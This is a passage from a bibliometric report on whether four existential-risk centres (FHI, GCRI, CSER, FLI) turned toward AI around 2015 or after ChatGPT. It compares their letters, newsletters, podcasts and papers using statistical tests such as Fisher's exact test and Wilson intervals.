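| 2017 | Support for a UN ban on nuclear weapons | Nuclear war | 3,789 |
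| 2018 | Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons | AI weapons | 5,218 |
| 2019 | Health workers on autonomous weapons | AI weapons | 276 |
| 2020 | Foresight in AI regulation | AI | Not shown |
| 2022 | Against nuclear escalation in Ukraine | Nuclear war | 998 |
| 2023 | Pause on giant AI experiments | AI | 31,810 |
| 2023 | AI licensing | AI | Not shown |
| 2024 | Long-view leadership, with The Elders | Climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI | 2,672 |
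| 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | AI | 134,015 |
| 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | AI | Not shown |

Twelve of the 15 (80 per cent) are mainly about AI. Including the letter written with The Elders, which also mentions AI, raises the share to 87 per cent. The share is 68 per cent if the four letters on autonomous weapons count as half each, because they are as much about warfare as AI, and The Elders' letter counts as a quarter.

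FLI's letters have focused on AI from the start, so they don't support the idea that it turned to AI later. All three letters from 2015 concern AI, and FLI released the first when it was less than a year old. AI's share was slightly higher in 2015–2019 (seven of eight letters) than since 2020 (five of seven). However, the letters on AI weapons all come from the first period. If these are not counted as AI letters, AI accounts for three of the first eight letters and five of the last seven. The focus within AI therefore shifted from weapons to AI systems in general, though the numbers are so small that one or two letters could erase the shift.

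Counting signatures instead gives a result heavily weighted towards AI. The 11 letters with public totals have 230,237 signatures, 97 per cent of them on letters about AI, including AI weapons. The superintelligence statement alone has 58 per cent, while the two nuclear letters have 2 per cent. People may be more willing to sign letters about AI, or FLI may promote those letters harder, but the totals can't be used to tell which.

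The latest letters also present the danger as broader than extinction. The superintelligence statement, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, asks for a ban until the public wants the technology and scientists agree that it is safe. The institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, warns of lost jobs, concentrated power and harm to childhood, family and faith. Both are plainly about AI, but anyone counting letters about catastrophic risk would have to decide whether to include the declaration.

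### FLI's newsletters

FLI's newsletter is the best series for tracking its communications, because it has appeared for a decade and FLI alone chooses the contents. The fairest way to compare issues from different years is by lead item or title, because the archive doesn't show every item for recent years.

| Issues | Number | Led by AI | Led by nuclear war | Led by something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
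| March, spring and September 2016 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| March–June and August 2020 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| September 2022–August 2023 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| May–December 2024 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

Nuclear weapons were a major theme of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) communications in 2016. *FLI Spring Newsletter 2016* (2016) opens with a new campaign to persuade investors to divest from nuclear weapons makers, and reports that the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had agreed to do so with its $1 billion pension fund. *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) leads with the AI researchers FLI had funded, but only three of its ten items are mainly about AI. Two more concern Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a world run by software copies of human minds. The rest cover nuclear risk, biotechnology, Mars and the failure of the internet.

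AI accounts for eight of the 19 items in FLI's March and September issues (42 per cent), or ten (53 per cent) if Hanson's book is counted. So about half of the items were about other subjects, even just after the supposed first turn.

The 2020 sample is broader still. *FLI March, 2020 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020) leads with Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, *FLI April, 2020 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020) with what Covid-19 can teach about catastrophic risk, and *FLI May, 2020 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020) with an interview on global priorities. *FLI June, 2020 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020) leads with AI, featuring a conversation between Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. *FLI August, 2020 Newsletter* (Yelizarova, 2020) puts autonomous weapons first and nuclear testing second. The pandemic must have pushed AI down the list that spring, so the sample probably understates how prominently the newsletter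 usually features AI.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) narrowed its newsletter towards AI later. In autumn 2022 it devoted two issues in a row to nuclear war, one on a grant programme and one on its letter about Ukraine. The *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022) also asked readers to nominate candidates for a $50,000 prize that had gone to people who eradicated smallpox and fixed the ozone layer. The titles archived in FLI's *Our content* show AI becoming the main subject during 2023, with the pause letter in March and the European Union's AI Act in May, though the July headline was about a simulation of nuclear war.

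From May 2024 onwards, AI leads every issue except the year-end reviews, and the Future of Life Institute gave even the 2024 review a subtitle about AI companies' poor safety grades. By then, other dangers mostly appeared in connection with AI. The August 2025 issue, for example, advertised an item on how AI increases nuclear risk. The subtitles of the 11 issues from February to early December 2026 name 32 topics, and the only one that clearly reaches beyond technology is an update on the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbol of how close humanity is to catastrophe.

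This is the sharpest change in any of FLI's records, and its timing fits the release of ChatGPT better than it fits 2015. The samples are small, however, and the gap from September 2023 to April 2024 makes it unclear when nuclear headlines stopped. FLI has also added four specialist newsletters, all about AI, which cover autonomous weapons, the EU AI Act, global AI governance and AI policy. Counting them would raise AI's share further.

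### FLI's podcasts

Podcast episodes stayed varied for longer. An episode list on a podcast site, Podm8's *230 Episodes*, gives eight FLI episodes for 2016.

| Period | Episodes | Mainly on AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8 | 2, or 3 with *The Age of Em* | 25% or 38% |
| 1 April–15 June 2020 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 9 July–1 October 2021 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 13–27 October 2022 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

In 2016 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast had more episodes on nuclear risk (three) than on AI. Podm8 lists interviews in spring 2020 on forecasting, synthetic biology and Covid-19, and a run from summer 2021 on UFOs, the Pentagon's view of climate change, the ozone layer and biological risks. The lack of AI episodes that summer is partly chance, since FLI had released an hour and 41 minutes of audio on the promises and perils of AI a few weeks earlier, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore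 every episode of the podcast Future of Life Institute Podcast*. In October 2022 FLI released two episodes on nuclear winter and one on forecasting advanced AI.

Counting the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) podcasts on AI for 2025 would require that year's episode titles, because FLI's subject tags are unreliable. In July 2024 the filters on FLI's *Open Letters* page covered 279 podcasts, of which 114 (41 per cent) were tagged as AI in one set of tags and only 61 (22 per cent) in another. On FLI's *Newsletters* page in May 2026, the number of podcasts tagged as AI still appeared to be 114. FLI had released many episodes in between, so its staff had almost certainly stopped tagging them. The same filters list only five open letters on AI, while a reader would count twelve.

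### The missing CSER sample

CSER sends out a short monthly newsletter, but there is no matching sample of issues from 2016, 2020 and 2025. Two coders could sort the lead items of a dozen or so issues in about a day. This would add some evidence on CSER, the least documented of the four centres, whose papers, staff and grants also leave its AI share uncertain.

The available material is scattered. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced FLI's research-priorities letter on 11 January 2015, the same day FLI did, and reported that all three of CSER's founders had signed it. CSER had no postdoctoral researchers at the time, so its public connection with AI came before its research on AI and most of its other research. Because the post concerns another centre's letter, adding up the centres' communications would count the same event twice.

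### Before or after the research

FLI's first two grant rounds, in 2015 and 2018, went entirely to AI, but most of the prominent items in its newsletters and podcasts in 2016 and 2020 were about other risks. The EA Forum's profile of FLI names the 16 people who won the institute's prize from 2017 to 2022, none of them for work on AI. The winners include two Soviet officers who helped to avert nuclear war and the scientists who discovered nuclear winter.

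By 2024 FLI's newsletters focused on AI more than its grants did. AI was the lead story in eight of that year's nine issues, or 89 per cent, while its share of the grant dollars with named recipients was between 30 and 81 per cent. FLI was still funding research on the effects of nuclear war, but the newsletter headlines didn't mention it.

FHI's public work on AI also came after its research had shifted to the subject. Its staff's two best-known popular books on AI, Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, both date from 2014, three years after that shift, and its mission page never made the same change. GCRI's talks changed focus faster than its papers, but in 2022 they shifted away from AI.

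### Does the press decide?

A centre could reply that it talks about other risks too, but journalists report only what it says about AI. This defence is strongest for FHI. Sandberg writes that its members often worried about too much media exposure, which took up time and could set off "cascades of misunderstanding". He quotes four tabloid-style headlines about the institute, three about AI, including one on a "Skynet-style AI", and one about hibernating alien robots. He chose them because they were funny, so they aren't a fair sample, but they show how little control FHI had over its image.

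Public interest in FHI extended well beyond AI. Journalists regularly called Sandberg about human enhancement, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and extraterrestrial life. Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation inspired an off-Broadway play and a novel that won the Prix Goncourt, and his fable about a dragon that stands for death became several animated films.

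Current events can also draw a centre's attention away from AI. In 2022 GCRI turned to public commentary because the war in Ukraine, a summer of extreme weather and the collapse of the cryptocurrency company FTX had put catastrophic risk into the news. Most of that coverage, and most of GCRI's talks, had nothing to do with AI. Baum concluded that the field had very few people willing to explain such events to the public.

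The defence is weakest for FLI's newsletter, since no outside editor chooses its contents. FLI might answer that a monthly digest has to follow the news, which was full of AI after 2022, but the war in Ukraine was also continuing. In January 2025 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved the Doomsday Clock to 89 seconds to midnight. The Federation of American Scientists noted that this was the closest it had ever been and attributed the move mainly to growing nuclear arsenals, rising temperatures and disruptive technologies. FLI's newsletter at the end of that month led with the Vatican's views on AI, and the clock wasn't among the highlights in its subtitle.

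## Testing for turning points around 2015 and after 2022

FLI's newsletters turned to AI within about two years of ChatGPT's release, GCRI's papers did so in 2017, and FHI's hiring did in 2011. Such dates are hard to rely on because a small centre's AI share varies a lot from year to year. A turning point has to start a lasting change in the share, either to a clearly different level or to a different trend. GCRI's nine AI publications in 2021 were a spike, not a turning point, because the share fell back the following year.

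### Fixing the date in advance

The simplest test is to choose a date before looking at the counts, then compare AI's share of output on either side of it. ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is a good choice because none of the centres controlled it. GCRI's annual reports list 36 publications for 2018–2022, 15 of them (42 per cent) mainly on AI, and seven for 2023–2024, two of them (29 per cent) mainly on AI. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, if the 17 AI publications were spread at random among all 43, the last seven would include two or fewer about 42 per cent of the time. So GCRI's AI share did not rise after 2022, and its fall could easily be chance.

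The result is different for FLI's newsletters. AI was the lead topic in three of the eight issues sampled from 2016 and 2020 (38 per cent) and in 19 of the 21 issues from May 2024 to the end of 2025 (90 per cent). A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The comparison excludes issues from September 2022 to August 2023 because ChatGPT was released in that period.

A before-and-after comparison can mistake a steady trend for a turn. Suppose that a centre's AI share climbs by 3 points every year, from 10 per cent in 2012 to 46 per cent in 2024. It averages 13 per cent before 2015 and 32.5 per cent from 2015 onwards, although nothing happened in 2015. The usual remedy is to fit a line that may change at the chosen year, T:

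share in year t = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D

D is 0 before year T and 1 from then on, b is the yearly trend before T, c is any jump at T, and d is the change in the trend. A turning point requires c or d to be clearly different from zero. With four unknowns and only seven years of GCRI reports, the estimates would be almost worthless, so this report uses the simple comparison for a centre that small.

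The coder also has to set the delay between a decision and its results before looking at the counts. A newsletter can respond to an event within a month, while papers may take two years. A coder who accepts any delay from zero to three years can easily attribute a rise in any year from 2015 to 2018 to events in 2015. GCRI's rise in 2017 fits a two-year delay after its 2015 grant from FLI, but that delay was proposed when the 2017 rise was already visible in the counts.

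### Letting the data choose the date

Alternatively, a researcher can try every possible date and keep the one that separates the data best. GCRI's seven years of annual reports have six possible split dates.

| Break between | AI share before | AI share after |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 and 2019 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 15 of 37 (41%) |
| 2019 and 2020 | 3 of 11 (27%) | 14 of 32 (44%) |
| 2020 and 2021 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
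| 2021 and 2022 | 15 of 27 (56%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| 2022 and 2023 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| 2023 and 2024 | 15 of 38 (39%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The best split is between 2021 and 2022. It is a fall in the AI share, and it came before ChatGPT's release.

Fisher's test gives a probability of about 0.5 per cent for a fall this large by chance, but that figure would be correct only if the researcher had chosen the date beforehand. The researcher tried six dates and would have accepted a rise or a fall at each, which allowed up to 12 ways to get a striking result. Multiplying by 12 gives an upper limit of about 7 per cent, which is weak evidence for a turn.

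The same problem arises when a researcher looks at many records and reports the one with a step in it. Four centres and four kinds of evidence make 16 combinations. If no centre had ever changed, testing each combination separately at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce at least one false turn 56 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). FLI's newsletters are one of those 16 series, so the result of under 1 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Its main strength is that an outside event set the date.

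### What an interval means for a complete list

A confidence interval gives the range of underlying shares that fit an observed count reasonably well. The familiar formula for the margin of error fails on small counts. For nine AI papers out of nine it gives 100 per cent, plus or minus nothing. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

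Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For GCRI's two AI papers out of six in 2018, the numerator is 0.653 ± 0.495 and the denominator is 1.640, so the interval runs from 10 to 70 per cent.

| Year | Mainly on AI | AI share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 10–70% |
| 2019 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4–62% |
| 2020 | 3 of 7 | 43% | 16–75% |
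| 2021 | 9 of 9 | 100% | 70–100% |
| 2022 | 0 of 9 | 0% | 0–30% |
| 2023 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0–66% |
| 2024 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 12–77% |

Any constant AI share from 16 to 62 per cent would fit every year except 2021 and 2022. The intervals for those two years are far from overlapping, even if the doubtful 2022 survey counts as AI, which widens the 2022 interval to 2–43 per cent.

However, GCRI's list is complete, so its AI share for 2021 was exactly 100 per cent. When a sample comes from a list of known length, statisticians multiply the margin of error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the length of the list and n is the size of the sample. Coding 20 of CSER's 35 papers in a year would reduce the margin by about a third, and coding all 35 would reduce it to zero.

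The interval is still useful for judging whether GCRI had changed direction, though not for establishing what it published in 2021. GCRI's output in any year depends partly on luck, such as how quickly referees respond and which project finishes first. The interval estimates the centre's tendency to produce AI work, assuming that each publication independently has the same chance of being about AI. A change of direction is a change in that tendency.

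Publications from one centre aren't independent draws, so the interval is too narrow. Gordon Irlam, for example, funded much of GCRI's AI work in 2021. If the nine publications came from only three independent projects, the interval for three out of three would be 44–100 per cent. The interval also doesn't allow for coding mistakes or disputed dates. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of papers from AI conferences, includes the same warning that its Wilson intervals cover sampling error but not classification error.

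The two samples of CSER papers are too small to show whether AI's share of the centre's output rose. CSER (2022) lists twelve papers from May to September 2021, on subjects including future foods, volcanic risk and population ethics. Four (33 per cent) concern AI, with one each on benchmarks, government monitoring of AI development, regulation, and the adoption of AI in Indian agriculture. In the sample from the winter of 2019–2020, one of the six papers was about AI. The Wilson intervals are 14–61 per cent for 2021 and 3–56 per cent for the earlier sample. By Fisher's test, a rise at least this large would occur by chance 44 per cent of the time if the underlying share hadn't changed. Both samples also fall between the two supposed turning points, so they couldn't date either one.

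Larger samples would help. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in AI's share from 25 to 40 per cent at the usual significance threshold, a coder needs about 150 papers on each side of the date, which at CSER means more than four years of output each way. A rise from 20 to 50 per cent needs only about 36 papers on each side, or roughly one year of CSER's output. Coding single years of CSER's papers would reveal a dramatic turn but could miss a moderate one. GCRI has never published enough papers to show anything but a dramatic turn.

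### Start dates, closures and weighting

The list of numbered technical reports on FHI's archive website starts in 2012, a year after the institute's pivot to AI, so it can't show that pivot. The share of those reports whose main topic is AI hardly changes after 2015, and someone with only that list would conclude that FHI had never turned to AI.

Publication delays can make a turning point appear later than it happened. If a centre switches to AI in January 2011 and its papers take one to four years to appear, the AI share of its output will rise until 2015. A test at 2015 would then show a difference, even though the centre made the decision four years earlier.

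The first year may also be unusual. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a study of publication records, found that the number of AI papers dipped in 2012 because some conferences did not take place. Measuring growth from 2012 would therefore exaggerate it.

Combining the centres creates further problems because there are several reasonable ways to average their AI shares. In this imaginary example, one large centre works mostly on other risks, while a small centre and a grantmaker focus on AI.

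| | Papers | Papers on AI | Spending | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large centre | 40 | 8 (20%) | $2m | $0.4m (20%) |
| Small centre | 5 | 4 (80%) | $0.2m | $0.16m (80%) |
| Grantmaker | 5 | 5 (100%) | $10m | $9m (90%) |

The average AI share of papers is 67 per cent if each centre counts equally, but 34 per cent if each paper counts equally, because the large centre publishes most of the papers. AI's share of total spending is 78 per cent, because the grantmaker has most of the money. The average by centre is suited to measuring how many institutions focus on AI, and the other two to measuring where the papers or the money went. Switching between these measures partway through a series would create a false turning point.

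If the large centre then closes, all three averages rise to about 90 per cent, although the other two centres have not changed. If it halves its output but keeps the same mix of subjects, the share by paper rises from 34 to 43 per cent and the share by centre stays the same. FHI shrank from 2020 and closed in April 2024, so any average of the four centres could be distorted in this way during the period when the second turning point should appear. The direction of the error is unknown, because nobody has counted FHI's AI share in its last years. The AI governance team's departure in 2021 causes a similar problem within FHI.

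One solution is to average only the centres with records on both sides of the date. That leaves FHI and GCRI for 2015, and CSER, FLI and GCRI for 2022. But an average of the surviving centres can't represent those that closed. It is safer to publish each centre's series separately and treat any combined figure as secondary.

### The rise that would have happened anyway

AI has spread through almost every kind of research since 2012, so a centre's AI share might have risen even if its leaders had changed nothing. Hajkowicz and colleagues found that AI's share of all publications, the broadest baseline, had reached 5.3 per cent by 2021. The number of AI publications grew by an average of 26 per cent a year over the last five years of their data, up from 17 per cent a year before that.

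The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers more recent years. AI-related work rose from under 1 per cent of natural-science publications in 2010 to 6.8 per cent in 2025, and the number of these publications grew by 26 per cent that year. In earth science, the field closest to work on volcanoes and climate, the share reached 8.8 per cent. Within computer science, the number of AI papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, although growth slowed to 6.3 per cent in the last year.

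A centre that merely followed the natural sciences would have gained about six percentage points in fifteen years, far less than GCRI's rise from zero to 40 per cent or more. But the natural-science counts include researchers who use AI as a tool, so they are closest to the any-mention rule. Comparing them with a main-topic count would overstate the rise to expect from a centre that merely followed other researchers.

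Research on AI safety is a closer comparison for the centres' AI work, and it has grown much faster.

| Count | What it covers | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI safety, very broadly defined, in English-language articles | 2018–2023 | Up 312% in number |
| Silva | AI safety, narrowly defined, at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | From 0.5% to 6.4% of papers |
| LessWrong post | AI safety at three machine-learning conferences | 2019–2026 | From 0.3% to 8.3% of papers |

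*Still a drop in the bucket*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that although safety work had grown, it was still only about 2 per cent of all AI research because the rest was growing too. The observatory used a machine-learning model to find the articles and warns that the model sometimes makes mistakes.

The conference counts show a turning point more clearly than anything in the centres' records. Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 (1.5 per cent of those accepted) and 580 in 2024 (4.0 per cent). *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the LessWrong post in the table, gives 1.5 and 4.2 per cent for the same two years. From 2021 onwards, the share in the post grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 every year except 2024, when it grew by a factor of 2.7. The two counts do not independently confirm each other, because both include the same three big conferences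 and use DeepSeek language models to classify papers from titles and abstracts. They also cover only technical papers, which the four centres seldom publish.

Technical researchers with no connection to the centres turned to safety in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Most of the growth came from newcomers. According to the LessWrong post, organisations or funders specialising in AI safety were behind five of the nine safety papers in 2019 but only 150 of 954 in 2026. A matching rise at a centre in 2024 would therefore be part of a wider trend, not specific to existential-risk institutions.

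The turn around 2015 can also be compared with growth in the wider field, though less precisely. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* found that the number of papers grew much faster after 2015 in all five subfields it covers, probably because of deep learning and larger datasets. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, found increasing growth since 2016. GCRI's first surge in AI papers, in 2017, came when researchers elsewhere were also writing more about AI.

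Press coverage is the natural baseline for newsletters, talks and open letters. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the Nexis news database for articles covering both subjects. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, with a clear rise from around 2017. She ran the search on 8 June 2023, so her count covers only part of that year. The total doesn't separate coverage before and after ChatGPT's release, although Nerlich describes the discussion as exploding in 2023.

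Coverage of AI and coverage of extinction by AI also rose at different rates. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles, found many more articles on AI from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased most and those about long-term risks increased more modestly, while most articles made no central argument about risk. A newsletter that follows the news would therefore carry more AI stories, but not necessarily more about existential danger.

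The press is also a poor control group, because the centres helped create the coverage. Nerlich found that CSER and its co-founder Martin Rees dominated the British discussion for some time after the centre's launch in 2012, and FLI's pause letter was one of the main stories of spring 2023. Subtracting the rise in press coverage from a centre's own rise would remove part of the effect the centre caused.

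Subtracting a baseline's rise in AI share from a centre's can give a different answer from comparing their proportional growth. If a centre goes from 20 to 30 per cent while all research goes from 3 to 5.3 per cent, the centre gains more percentage points (10 against 2.3), but its share grows by a smaller factor (1.5 against 1.8). It is more informative to multiply the baseline share by the centre's output, which gives the number of AI papers the centre would have published if it had matched the baseline. For GCRI's articles, the best baseline is the AI share of the literature on catastrophic risk, which is stable at a quarter.

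| Period | GCRI articles | AI articles expected at 25% | AI articles counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 19 | 4.75 | 0 |
| 2017–2019 | 20 | 5 | 8 or 9 |
| 2020–2022 | 13 | 3.25 | 11 or 12 |
| 2023–2024 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 |

GCRI wrote less about AI than its field did before 2017, somewhat more for the next three years and far more in 2020–2022, and then returned to the field's average. If each article had a one-in-four chance of being about AI, eight or more out of 20 would occur by luck about 10 per cent of the time, so the rise in 2017 may be little more than GCRI catching up with its field. On the same assumption, the share in 2020–2022 is too high to be luck, but Irlam's funding explains much of it.

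### The record for each centre

In the table below, "no judgement" means that the records are missing, too small or too inconsistent to support an answer either way.

| Centre | Evidence | Turn around 2015? | Turn after 2022? | Another date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Publications | No judgement | No judgement | 2011 |
| FHI | Staff | No | No judgement | 2011 |
| FHI | Grants received | No judgement | No judgement | No judgement |
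| FHI | Public communications | No judgement | No judgement | 2014, for popular books |
| GCRI | Publications | Yes, after a two-year delay | No | A fall in 2022 |
| GCRI | Staff | No judgement | No judgement | No judgement |
| GCRI | Grants received | No judgement | No judgement | No judgement |
| GCRI | Public communications | No | No judgement | Away from AI in February 2022 |
| CSER | All four kinds | No judgement | No judgement | No judgement |
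| FLI | Publications | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| FLI | Staff | No judgement | No judgement | No judgement |
| FLI | Grants made | No, all on AI from the start | Weak yes | A fall in 2021–2022 |
| FLI | Public communications | No | Yes, for newsletters | None |

The 2011 date for FHI's turning point depends more on Sandberg's history than on staff numbers, which could not have established it alone. None of the five research fellows who joined before 2011 worked mainly on AI, compared with three of the 12 who joined in 2011–2016. That difference would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the hiring pattern had not changed. However, the conferences, the drafts of *Superintelligence* and the hiring of Armstrong and Dewey all point to 2011.

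A turning point at GCRI around 2015 has much better numerical support. If its 21 clearly AI-related articles had been spread at random among all 62, the chance of finding none among the 19 from 2013–2016 would be less than one in 10,000. That chance would still be small after correcting for a date chosen after seeing the data. The cause is uncertain, because the 2015 grant and the general growth of AI research would both produce a rise at about that time.

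The "yes" for FLI's grants is weak because a single call for proposals on nuclear war lowered AI's share in 2022, and the later rise only returned it to about its 2015 and 2018 levels.
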